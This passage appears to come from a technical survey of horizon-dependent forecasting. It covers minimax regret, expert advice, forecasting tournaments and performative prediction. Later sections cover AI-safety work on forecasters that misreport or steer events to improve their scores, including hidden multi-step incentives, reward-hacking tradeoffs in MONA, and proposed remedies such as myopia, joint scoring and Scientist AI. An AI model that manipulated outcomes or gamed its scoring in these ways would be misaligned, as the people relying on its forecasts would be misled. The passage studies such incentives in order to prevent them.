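NML's regret is log L(x) − log p(x), which equals log S_n for every x. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) calls such a strategy "equalizing". No other forecaster has a lower worst-case regret. Probabilities sum to 1, so a forecaster that gives one sequence more probability than NML does must give another sequence less, and its regret on that second sequence exceeds log S_n. This argument requires S_n to be finite, and *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (2026) states the same condition for the result.

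To get a forecast for a single toss, write W(x) for the sum of L over all full-length sequences that begin with x. After the tosses x, the probability of heads is

q = W(xH) / (W(xH) + W(xT))

Backward induction gives the same formula. At each toss the forecaster chooses q so that the worst regret it can still suffer is the same whether heads or tails comes next. The sums in W run to the end of the game, so the formula depends on k.

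### One head, three different forecasts

One example is the forecast for the second toss after the first has come up heads. In a two-toss game, L is 1 for HH, because θ = 1 predicts it perfectly, and 1/4 for HT, where the best θ is 1/2. In a three-toss game, L is (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/27 for a two-to-one split in either direction. In a four-toss game, L is 27/256 for a three-to-one split and 16/256 for an even split.

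| Tosses in the game | k at the second toss | W(HH) | W(HT) | Probability of another head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 4/27 = 31/27 | 4/27 + 4/27 = 8/27 | 31/39 = 0.795 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 + (27 + 27 + 16)/256 = 326/256 | (27 + 16 + 16 + 27)/256 = 86/256 | 326/412 = 0.791 |

After the forecaster has seen one head, the same calculation gives 0.780 for a ten-toss game and 0.762 for a hundred-toss game, and it approaches 0.75 as the game gets longer.

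If the second toss is the last, a second head would make θ = 1 a perfect rule in hindsight, so the forecaster leans toward heads to limit its regret. With more tosses to come, HH may still turn into a mixed sequence that no fixed θ predicts well, so the forecaster has less reason to lean toward heads. Using the two-toss forecast in the three-toss game would slightly increase the worst-case regret. HTH and HTT would share a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so at least one of them would get 0.05 or less. The regret on that sequence would be at least log(0.148/0.05) = 1.086, compared with 1.061 for NML.

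The effect is at most five percentage points here and shrinks as evidence accumulates. After nine heads in ten tosses, the NML forecast is 0.866 if one toss is left and approaches 0.864 as the game gets longer.

### When the horizon drops out

The limit of 0.75 is also the forecast of a simple rule that ignores k, the Bayesian mixture with the Jeffreys prior. A *Bayesian mixture* starts with a prior (a set of weights on the possible values of θ), updates the weights after each toss, and forecasts with the weighted average of θ. The *Jeffreys prior* weights each value in proportion to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about θ. For a coin, this rule forecasts (heads + ½) / (tosses + 1), which is 0.75 after a single toss that lands heads, however many tosses remain. Someone whose belief about the coin is the Jeffreys prior would honestly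 report the same forecast, so the baseline result applies to it.

Ignoring k slightly increases the worst-case regret. In the two-toss game, the mixture gives HH a probability of 0.375, for a regret of 0.981, while NML guarantees a regret of at most 0.916. As the game gets longer, the mixture's excess over the minimax regret on an all-heads sequence rises toward ½ log 2, about 0.35, while the minimax regret itself keeps growing, roughly like ½ log n. The excess comes from sequences in which the best θ is at or near 0 or 1. *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues, 2013) reports a known result that the Jeffreys mixture is asymptotically minimax if the comparison set stays away from these extremes. Some refinements depend on the horizon again, such as the asymptotically minimax mixture in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret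 by Bayes Mixtures* (2024), whose weights depend on the sample size n.

*Sequential* NML treats every toss as though it were the last, so after one head it forecasts a 0.8 chance of another in a game of any length. Its forecasts don't depend on the horizon because, like an agent with a fixed lookahead, it always looks the same distance ahead. Bartlett and colleagues cite a 2011 proof that the regret of sequential NML is within a constant of the optimum for exponential families in general, and say that looking only one step ahead "does not hurt much".

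Their own paper asks when looking one step ahead is exactly optimal. It covers one-parameter *exponential families*, a class of distributions with the form h(x)exp(θx − A(θ)) that includes the normal, coin-toss and Poisson distributions. The answer is essentially three families:

- normal distributions with a fixed variance;
- gamma distributions with a fixed shape;
- the Tweedie family of order 3/2, which describes the sum of a random number of exponentially distributed amounts.

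Smooth one-to-one transformations of these, such as the Pareto and Rayleigh distributions, also qualify. In these families, the minimax forecaster, sequential NML and the Jeffreys mixture make the same predictions.

The horizon can cancel out of a forecast, as it does for normally distributed readings. Suppose the readings have a variance of 1 around an unknown mean, and the first is 20. The minimax forecast for the second is a normal distribution with mean 20 and variance 2, however many readings follow. Summing over later readings multiplies the weight of every possible second reading by the same number, and normalizing removes it. For a coin, the corresponding sums change the ratio of W(HH) to W(HT) from 4 to 3.875 to 3.79 as the horizon grows from two flips to three to four.

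Bartlett and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that the horizon does not matter exactly when sequential NML's probabilities do not depend on the order of the observations. This condition fails for a coin on the third toss, where sequential NML gives HHT a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 4/31 = 0.0516 and HTH a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05.

For all three families S_n is infinite, so a minimax forecaster exists only if the first observation or two are not scored. Unconditioned NML therefore depends on the horizon in every one-parameter exponential family where it exists. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of all models. The minimax forecaster in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024), where each question comes with background information, also takes the horizon T as an input.

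Exact optimality is a demanding standard, and a forecaster that ignores T can come close to it in much larger problems. In August 2026, Aggarwal, in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, analyzed yes-or-no events whose log-odds are a weighted sum of all past inputs, each an independent random sign. The weight on the input from j steps earlier is unknown, but its size is at most r_j, and these limits add up to at most B. Regret here means expected loss in excess of the true conditional probabilities, a different comparison from the best rule in hindsight. The smallest worst-case regret over T rounds is at most ½Γ, where

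Γ = Σ log(1 + (T − j + 1) r_j²), summing over j from 1 to T

The factor T − j + 1 is the number of predictions that the weight at lag j can influence. A single Bayesian mixture, with an independent normal prior of variance r_j² on each weight, attains this upper bound for every T without taking T as an input.

Aggarwal also proves a lower bound of about 0.0074Γ when B is at most 1, and a smaller one when B is larger. The mixture therefore attains the minimax rate up to a constant factor, but the upper bound is at least about 68 times the lower bound. In some cases, including when only finitely many weights can be nonzero, the exact leading constant is ½, so the mixture is optimal to leading order even though it ignores T. The paper's second predictor needs less computation but has a guarantee only for a known horizon. An engineer might therefore use a horizon-dependent forecaster to reduce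 computation, even where a good forecaster that ignores T exists.

### Following one of two experts

Horizon effects are much larger when the loss is linear in the forecast. In *prediction with expert advice*, a forecaster at each step chooses an expert to follow, or divides its probability among the experts, and then sees each expert's gain. Its regret is the best expert's total gain minus its own expected total. If one of two experts always predicts rain and the other always predicts dry weather, following the first with probability q is equivalent to forecasting rain with probability q and being scored by absolute error.

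Thomas Cover solved the two-expert case with a known horizon in 1965. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2014) gives his solution a simple interpretation. The forecaster follows each expert with the probability that it would finish ahead if fair coin flips decided which expert gained at each remaining step. If the game ends in a tie, the expert that was ahead just before the tie counts as finishing ahead.

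Suppose the "rain" expert leads by one. On the last step, the forecaster should follow it with probability 100%. That probability is 75% when one or two steps remain after the current one, 62% when ten remain, and 54% when a hundred remain. The lead is the same size in each case, but it is more likely to last when fewer steps remain.

The worst-case regret is about √(T/2π), or 0.399√T, which is half a random walk's average distance from its starting point after T steps. For T = 100, this is about 4. Cover's method takes computing time proportional to T², but *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives a faster known-horizon algorithm with regret of at most √(T/2π) + 1.3.

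Gravin and colleagues also solve the game when it stops at random, with probability δ at each step. The forecaster follows the leader with probability

1 − ½ξ^d, where ξ = (1 − √(1 − (1 − δ)²)) / (1 − δ)

and d is the size of the lead. No clock appears in the formula. With δ = 0.01 and a lead of one, the answer is 57% at every step. As in the corridor, random stopping removes the dependence on k.

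In a harder version, the forecaster does not know when the game will stop and needs a good guarantee at every moment. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, proved that the lowest regret a forecaster with two experts can guarantee at every time t is about 0.653√t. This is 64% more than the known-horizon value, so at t = 100 the best guarantee is a regret of about 6.5 instead of 4. Before this result, researchers knew only that the constant lay between 0.564 and 0.833.

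Their optimal rule doesn't use k, but it does use the number of steps elapsed. By their formula, an expert that leads by one gets 59% in round 10 and 53% in round 100. In a game with a known length of 100 rounds, Cover's rule moves the other way, giving the same lead 54% in round 10 and 100% in round 100. If every training episode has the same length, elapsed and remaining time always add up to that length, so seeing only that a system's forecasts drift within episodes doesn't show which of the two it responds to.

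The "doubling trick" is a cruder way to do without the horizon. It restarts a known-horizon algorithm every time the step count reaches a power of two, which keeps the regret proportional to √t but with a larger constant. A forecaster built this way would show end effects before steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, even though the game continues past them.

The most common practical method, *multiplicative weights*, increases the weight on each expert exponentially with its total gain. Its step size, which controls how fast the weights respond, can be fixed in advance from T. In a 100-step game with two experts, the standard choice gives an expert that leads by one about 56% of the weight, in the first rounds and in the last. The forecast for a given lead therefore depends on the horizon but not on k. The method guarantees a regret of at most about 5.9, nearly two units more than Cover's rule.

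Not knowing T may matter less when there are many experts. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) reports that the best known regret bound for multiplicative weights is larger by a factor of √2 when the horizon is unknown. Harvey and colleagues conjecture that, with a better algorithm, this gap disappears as the number of experts grows.

### A tournament with one prize

Competing against rivals makes a forecaster's predictions depend on the time remaining, even if it knows the true probabilities. Suppose two forecasters compete for a single prize, which goes to the one with the lower total Brier score. With one question left, one forecaster is 0.1 points behind. The true chance of "yes" is 0.6, and the leader will report 0.6.

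If the trailing forecaster also reports 0.6, both forecasters add the same loss, and it finishes 0.1 behind whatever the answer. To win when the answer is "yes", it needs (1 − q)² to be less than 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06, so q must be above 0.755. A report of 0.76 therefore wins with probability 0.6. This report also raises the forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.0256, but the prize doesn't depend on that.

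With more questions to come, the forecaster can work backward. Assume that every question has the same chance of 0.6, independently, and that the rival always reports it. Let D be the deficit, and W_k(D) the best available chance of winning with k questions after the present one. Then

W_k(D) = max over q of { 0.6 W_{k−1}(D − 0.16 + (1 − q)²) + 0.4 W_{k−1}(D − 0.36 + q²) }

After the last question, the forecaster has won if D is negative. With one question left, its chance is therefore 1 if it is ahead, 0.6 if it is behind by less than 0.16, 0.4 if it is behind by between 0.16 and 0.36, and 0 beyond that. Repeating the calculation for a deficit of 0.1 gives:

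| Questions after this one (k) | Best report now | Chance of winning | Chance if it reports 0.6 now and plays optimally afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.755 | 60% | 0% |
| 1 | between 0.755 and 0.787 | 76% | 60% |
| 2 | about 0.508 | 78.4% | 76% |

With k = 1, the forecaster reports 0.76. If the answer is "yes", it takes the lead and can keep it by copying the rival on the last question. If the answer is "no", it is about 0.32 behind and can win only if it reports 0.2 or less on the last question, despite believing 0.6, and the answer is "no" again.

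With k = 2, its best strategy is to lean slightly the other way from the start. If it reports 0.508, a "no" puts it just ahead. After a "yes", it can make a larger bet on "no", and after a second "yes", a larger one still. It therefore loses only if all three answers are "yes", which has probability 0.6³ = 21.6%.

The belief, the evidence and the deficit are the same in all three rows, but the best report is 0.51 with three questions left and 0.76 with two or one. Misreporting on the current question raises the chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points with three questions left, 16 with two, and 60 with one. The example assumes that the forecaster knows exactly what its rival will report, which real competitors seldom do.

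A leader has the opposite incentive. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 with one question left and the rival reports 0.6, any report between 0.49 and 0.68 guarantees a win. A leader who believed the chance was 0.8 would therefore do best to report a number in that range, closer to the rival's.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes doing this. The mathematics department at the University of York runs prediction tournaments on soccer championships, and he was leading the first one, in 2010, with a few games to go. To protect his lead, he submitted much more cautious probabilities than he had calculated for those games. He noticed that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which the colleague in second place turned out to have been submitting throughout. This is one person's recollection, but unusually direct evidence of cause, because he knew both his honest estimates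 and his reason for departing from them.

### Competitions that reward honest reports

MacKay concludes that competitors should submit all their forecasts in advance. This prevents them from reacting to the standings, which caused the dependence on k in the example above. But it does not make honest reports optimal. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider a single event and two forecasters, who believe its chance is 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports more than 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8.

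Competitors act on such incentives. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results modeled both the games and the other entries, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Misreporting isn't always bad for the organizer. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which a simple average is more accurate with gamed forecasts than with honest ones, although they note that better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

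They prove that no deterministic competition can make honesty strictly best in all cases. A deterministic rule has only finitely many possible winners, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must lead to the same result. Their alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), draws the winner at random. For one event and n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

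1/n + (1/n) × (R_i − the average R of the others)

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1, with higher values better. With several events, the mechanism averages these probabilities over the events.

The chance of winning is now a sum of separate proper scores, plus terms the forecaster can't affect, so the baseline result applies again. With two forecasters and one question, reporting 0.76 instead of 0.6 against a rival at 0.6 lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 48.7%. Being behind on earlier questions lowers the chance by a fixed amount but doesn't change the best report on any remaining question. Witkowski and colleagues confirm that honesty stays optimal when forecasters report on later events after earlier ones have resolved.

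ELF's drawback is that luck plays a large part. When there are many forecasters, even the best of the n has at most a 2/n chance of winning. A variant, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, its probability of selecting the most accurate forecaster approaches 1. Honesty is optimal under I-ELF if forecasters can't learn anything about one event from news about another. If forecasts arrive over time, honesty also requires the organizer to hold back the lottery draws until the last forecast is in.

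Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, as far as they know, no meaningful competition has used ELF or a later mechanism that adds noise when choosing the winner and makes honesty approximately optimal. Organizers still prefer the standard design, partly because they don't want to pick winners at random.

*WOMAC* proposes a deterministic alternative that scores each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, with weights fitted to the outcomes. This is meant to remove the luck that makes gambling worthwhile. If the organizer could score reports against the true chance of 0.6, a report of 0.76 would always score worse than a report of 0.6. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that under such ideal scoring, for a broad range of distributions, no forecaster gains by misreporting if the others are honest. They acknowledge that the incentives under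 WOMAC itself, which only estimates the true chance, are hard to analyze. On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted forecasters' later performance better than scores from the standard design did.

### Objectives for AI forecasters

Whether an AI forecaster has a reason to respond to k depends on how training converts its scores into rewards. If training minimizes the sum or average of log losses or Brier scores over many questions, the baseline result applies. It still applies if training subtracts a benchmark, such as a market's score on the same question, provided the forecaster can't influence the benchmark. Dividing by a benchmark that depends on the outcomes, as the skill score does, can distort the forecaster's reports.

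The objective has the tournament form if the reward depends on the rank of a total score, or on whether the total passes a threshold. For example, a system might get a reward of 1 for beating a rival model over thirty questions, or a bonus for finishing below a set average Brier score. MacKay makes the same point about weather forecasters, who will report honestly only if their bonus is proportional to their score. To respond to k, a system would also need information about its current standing and the number of questions left. A system that answers each question in isolation could still learn to give overly extreme reports, but it couldn't adjust them as the end approached.

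Most public comparisons rank competitors by total score. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this as the standard design, used by Kaggle and by the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and they extend their criticism to machine-learning leaderboards. If a leaderboard scores a finished model once on hidden questions, the model can't react to its rank. Its developers can, if the questions resolve over several months and they are able to change the model or its instructions during that time. A late shift toward extreme forecasts could then reflect the developers' choices rather than what the model learned in training.

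Minimax regret is less common as an explicit training target, but the algorithm that combines several models' forecasts can introduce it. If the algorithm uses Cover's rule, or NML with a known T, the combined forecast will depend on k even if none of the underlying models does. A Bayesian mixture with a fixed prior adds no such dependence.

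## Forecasts that change later events

Performative forecasts affect events, unlike forecasts of the coin tosses in the previous section. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the examples of inflation forecasts that change what consumers buy and crime forecasts that change where police go. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020.

A forecaster can improve its score by changing the chance of the event it describes or by making later events easier to predict. Only the second effect makes the best forecast depend on k, but some ways of removing that effect don't remove the first.

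### Changing the event being forecast

Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is f(q) = 0.36 + 0.4q, where q is the published probability of a run. A forecast is honest here if it equals the chance that results from publishing it, so that q = f(q). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a *fixed point*. The only fixed point in this example is 0.6.

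The honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecast of 0.8 raises the chance of a run to 0.68, and its expected loss is (0.8 − 0.68)² + 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.232. The forecaster is now wrong by twelve percentage points, but the run has become more predictable, and the gain outweighs the error. In fact 0.8 is the best possible report. If f is a straight line with slope α, and the best report lies between 0 and 1, calculus gives

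q − f(q) = α(q − 0.5)

The best report is therefore further from 50% than the true chance is, and the gap grows with the forecaster's influence. The formula doesn't contain k, so 0.8 is the best report at every step if the forecast affects nothing else.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some other report has a better expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best report is almost never honest. For yes-or-no events under the Brier score, their bound on the error is equivalent to α/2, so a forecaster with a slope of 0.2 would misreport by at most ten percentage points. In their simulations, the worst cases reached this bound for slopes up to 0.5.

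They also generated 1,000 random ways five possible outcomes might respond to a forecast, and found the best report in 948 of them. The average distance between the reported and true distributions, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, was 0.100. These figures describe what an optimal forecaster would report, as the simulations didn't involve training a forecasting system.

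A different scoring rule helps only partly. If a designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the outcome of a yes-or-no event, some proper scoring rule makes the error as small as desired. But the penalty for an error of a given size must vary enormously with the probability, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may be much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2 than near 2/3. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

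Requiring honesty also doesn't determine which fixed point the forecaster chooses. In the paper's bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the true chance of a run once announced. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at 10% and 90% but 0.24 at 60%, so either extreme scores better than 60%. If the forecaster doesn't have to be honest, it minimizes its expected loss by reporting a 100% chance of a run. Under the paper's formula, that report makes the true chance 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054.

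### Making later events easier to predict

To isolate the second effect, suppose the present event has a chance of 0.5 regardless of the forecast, and k more events follow, one at each remaining step. The present forecast q raises the chance of each later event to 0.5 + 0.4q.

If later forecasts are honest, an event with chance p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which here equals 0.25 − 0.16q². The expected total is

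(q − 0.5)² + 0.25 + k(0.25 − 0.16q²)

The total is lowest at q = 1/(2 − 0.32k), or at q = 1 once k reaches 4.

| Steps remaining (k) | Best forecast now | Resulting chance of each later event | Expected total loss | Expected total loss if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none left | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.452 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.632 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.769 | 0.880 |

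The forecaster has the same evidence and the same belief of 0.5 in every row, so this is horizon dependence in the strict sense. The distortion is largest early on and disappears at the last step, so checking only the final forecast would not reveal it. Forecasters competing for a single prize can show the opposite pattern and be least honest near the end.

The example assumes that the forecaster knows how strong its influence is, that the influence lasts until the end, and that later forecasts are honest and influence nothing. Because those later forecasts influence nothing, the baseline result implies that making them honestly is also the best policy.

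The last assumption affects the numbers considerably. Suppose instead that every forecast influences only the next event, raising its chance to 0.5 + 0.4 times the forecast, and that the forecaster minimizes the total at every step. Backward induction gives a best first forecast of 0.50, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.69 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best first forecast still rises with k, but each additional step adds less, because the first forecast can affect distant events only through the forecasts in between.

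### Whether ordinary training rewards steering

These calculations describe a forecaster that minimizes its expected total loss while taking its own influence into account. Whether training would produce such a forecaster is a separate question, which AI safety researchers debated after Abram Demski published an online story in 2019 about a machine called Predict-O-Matic. In the story, people disagree over whether a system trained only to predict accurately would learn to manipulate events.

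One argument that it would not is based on how supervised learning works. The training program compares a forecast q with the recorded outcome y and corrects the system according to the derivative of (q − y)² with respect to q. The program treats y as a fixed number, even if the forecast helped to cause it, so this derivative is 2(q − y). If f(q) is the average outcome when the forecast is q, the average correction is 2(q − f(q)), which is zero at a fixed point, where the forecast equals the average outcome it leads to.

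For the bank with f(q) = 0.36 + 0.4q, this kind of training settles at the honest forecast of 0.6 rather than 0.8. In the example with k later events, it settles at 0.5 for every k. Training uses the later outcomes as data for later forecasts and does not use them to correct the first forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. They study procedures that improve the forecast while holding the outcome distribution fixed, then repeat with the new distribution. A bank forecaster that starts at 0.9 and is fully retrained each time would go to 0.72, 0.65, 0.62 and eventually 0.6. They prove that repeated gradient descent also converges to fixed points under suitable conditions.

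A system trained this way can still have a large effect on events. In the example with three honest forecasts, full retraining moves any initial forecast below 60% to 10%, and any above 60% to 90%. The initial forecast can therefore determine whether the bank is likely to survive, even though the training rewards neither result.

Unlike training on recorded outcomes, reinforcement learning on whole-episode scores gives a forecaster an incentive to make later events predictable, even if both methods use the Brier score. Suppose a system tries out different reports and receives a reward based on the total score for the episode. Policy-gradient training makes a report more likely if a good total followed it, whether the total was good because the report was accurate or because the report made later events predictable. With two events still to come, the average update pushes the forecast toward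 0.74.

Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise even if no one deliberately trains a model through the effects of its predictions:

- The model may search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Selection pressures other than gradient descent, such as economic competition, may favor models that steer.
- A model trained only on historical data may generalize badly to a setting where it can influence outcomes.
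- Developers may build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating.

Selection is perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose developers train several forecasters on historical data, run each in a separate live trial of four events, and keep the one with the lowest total loss. In the worked example, a version whose first forecast happens to be 0.96 has an expected total loss of 0.77, compared with 0.88 for an honest version. The developers would tend to keep the version that steers, although none of the gradient updates rewarded steering.

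Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested for such incentives experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance, so not seeing the behavior is weak evidence that the incentive isn't revealed. They therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner can be expected to pursue any incentive its training reveals.

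Carlsmith's example of an agent that can take 1 point or give 10 to the next day's agent has the structure of such a test. Over a thirty-day episode, taking every day earns 30 points. Giving on the first 29 days and taking on the last earns 291, the highest possible total. An agent scored on each day alone should take every day, so giving shows that training has revealed to the agent an incentive the designers meant to hide. The Q-learning agents mentioned earlier, which sometimes learned to give, come from these experiments.

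The experiments are old and used very simple agents. They showed that a one-step objective may fail to hide a multi-step incentive, but not that large forecasting models learn to steer events. Later work mainly cites the paper as a warning about training procedures. Hudson cites it in connection with population-based training, which trains many copies of a system and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Like the live trial above, this is a form of selection.

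### Scoring each step alone

The most direct remedy for the second effect is a myopic objective. It removes the terms for later events, so the best forecast in the worked example becomes 0.5 at every k. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) likewise assumes a myopic model, which does not "choose early outputs to make future predictions easier".

They treat this as an assumption about what training produces. They list things a language model might turn out to be, including a predictive model of the world and an agent that maximizes its long-run predictive accuracy. Such an agent could have an incentive to steer events even if training had scored each prediction separately.

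Scoring steps separately also doesn't remove the first effect if the system learns by reinforcement. A system that tries different reports on the bank run, and receives only the score for that event, still learns that 0.8 scores better than 0.6. The incentivized episode may also be longer than one step, as it was for the Q-learning agents, so setting the intended horizon to one doesn't guarantee that predictions stop depending on k.

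Strict myopia is a serious limitation for agents that act, because many useful actions bring benefits only later. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a method meant to keep some of the benefit of foresight. At each step, training optimizes only the sum of that step's immediate reward and an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. The agent can learn to take a step that looks useful to the overseer, but it gets no credit for a later success that depends on a strategy the overseer can't understand.

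The method doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting an error in the reward for a single step. *MONA* presents this as a tradeoff in which single-step exploits remain but are easier to deal with than multi-step ones.

In the worked example, the method's effect on horizon dependence would depend entirely on the overseer. If the overseer gives no approval for influence, the best forecast is 0.5 at every k. If the overseer rewards the forecaster for making later events more predictable, with approval of 0.16q² for each event still to come, the one-step objective has the same optimum as the total loss, and the best forecasts are again 0.50, 0.60, 0.74 and 0.96. The dependence on k would then come from the overseer's judgments, which people can inspect and correct more easily than a learned strategy. For an agent that takes actions, some dependence on the time remaining is desirable, because an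 overseer should stop approving steps toward a distant goal once there is no time to reach it.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes a remedy for cases where forecasts affect events by changing someone's decision. In one example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients can match their resulting chance of death, because a forecast above 70% leads to care and a 20% chance, while any other forecast leads to no extra care and a 90% chance. The forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger extra care. Its loss is 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13.

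The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. This removes the direct influence but creates a new incentive to lie. An honest forecaster would report a 20% chance of death with care and 90% without, the hospital would give the care, and the expected loss would be 0.16. The forecaster can get the hospital to withhold care by claiming that it would raise the chance of death above 90%. The hospital then never tests the false claim, and the accurate 90% forecast without care has an expected loss of 0.09.

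Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and rewarding each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If the hospital's choice makes the outcome easier to predict, all honest forecasts score higher by the same amount, so the gain cancels out. The hospital considers the most favorable forecast for each option, so a forecaster that honestly reports 20% with care can get the hospital to choose care, and the other forecaster then loses points for its false claim. Hudson proves that under this rule the decision maker takes its preferred action in every equilibrium. In a toy environment, training on this objective also removed steering that a model had already learned, faster than just removing the incentive to steer.

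The same cancellation would remove k from the worked example. A forecast that makes later events more predictable lowers both forecasters' later losses by 0.16q² per event, so the difference between their scores doesn't change. This requires the reward to be the difference in scores itself, because a prize for finishing ahead would bring back the tournament incentives. The forecasters also have to be about equally well informed. Hudson's main theorems assume that they all know the true probabilities, and a forecaster that predicted certain events better than its rival could still gain by making those events more common.

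### Training that ignores consequences

A more ambitious proposal would exclude the effects of forecasts from every part of training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* for "Scientist AI", a system that the research organization LawZero is building. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given a prior and a fixed set of data. No part of training may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what would happen if someone used its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on later outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the model by their errors after deployment, as in the live trial described above.

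The formal version of this requirement, *consequence invariance*, uses symmetry. Consider all the ways of relabeling possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior probabilities. Write σ for one such relabeling, and Q(y | x) for the predictor's probability of y given x. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every σ, wherever both questions are ones it can answer. A training objective is invariant if it gives Q and its relabeled version the same loss. A training process is invariant if relabeling the predictors before and after an update leaves the probability of that update unchanged. The idea is that an objective that preferred one future to another, equally likely one would give different results after the two were swapped. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is invariant. They do not require the predictor to be invariant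 during training, since an imperfect predictor will usually make uneven errors.

The paper illustrates the definition with a marker that moves one place left or right at each step. Any published forecast between 25% and 75% for a move right is correct, because it sets the chance of that move. A predictor could move the marker toward position 5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a move right when the marker is left of 5 and a 25% chance when it is right of 5. Swapping left and right is a valid relabeling here, so an invariant predictor that pushes toward 5 under some conditions must push equally toward −5 under the mirrored ones. This prevents it from steering toward 5 from both sides, but it can still steer toward 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place. How much invariance protects against steering depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper doesn't analyze.

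Predictions can still take account of a forecast's consequences when the training signal excludes them. The developers ask the predictor how likely an event would be if the system published a given forecast q, and a separate program then looks for a q that matches the answer. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI*, a less technical account of the project, that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

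If several values match, as with the three fixed points in the bank example, the program chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the predicted risk of harm. If none matches, it can choose the value with the smallest mismatch. In Hudson's hospital example, that value is 70%, but forecasting 70% also leaves patients without care, so the result would depend on the system's separate safety check.

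The paper's main theorem concerns dangerous predictors, defined as those whose use, even with a safety check in place, would raise the odds of a specified harmful event by more than a set amount. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands with similar training loss. At any point in training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization, and C limits how much training can increase that fraction within a band.

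The proof is short, but it assumes that such a C exists and that training never reaches kinds of predictor that had no chance of appearing at initialization. The bound is useful only if C and R are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The argument for a small C is that, under consequence invariance, training has no direct signal toward the dangerous predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't establish either for a specific system.

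Neither account of Scientist AI discusses whether forecasts would vary with the number of steps remaining, so any conclusion is an inference. Fornasiere and colleagues come closest, writing that the training signal "must be myopic" and that consequence invariance rules out optimizing for anticipated future performance. In the worked example, a predictor that reached its target, the posterior, would report 0.5 at every k, because the posterior has no term for the losses on later forecasts.

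The theorem doesn't guarantee this for an imperfect predictor. A forecast that drifts from 0.5 to 0.6 when one more event remains would make a predictor dangerous in the paper's sense only if it also raised the chance of the specified harm. The symmetry condition doesn't guarantee it either. Relabelings leave the past unchanged, and the past already includes the number of steps remaining if the organizers fixed the contest's length in advance. A relabeling therefore can't turn a question asked with three steps left into the same question with none left, so a predictor could satisfy the condition and still answer the two differently.

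## Predicting what a person will believe after a fixed number of arguments

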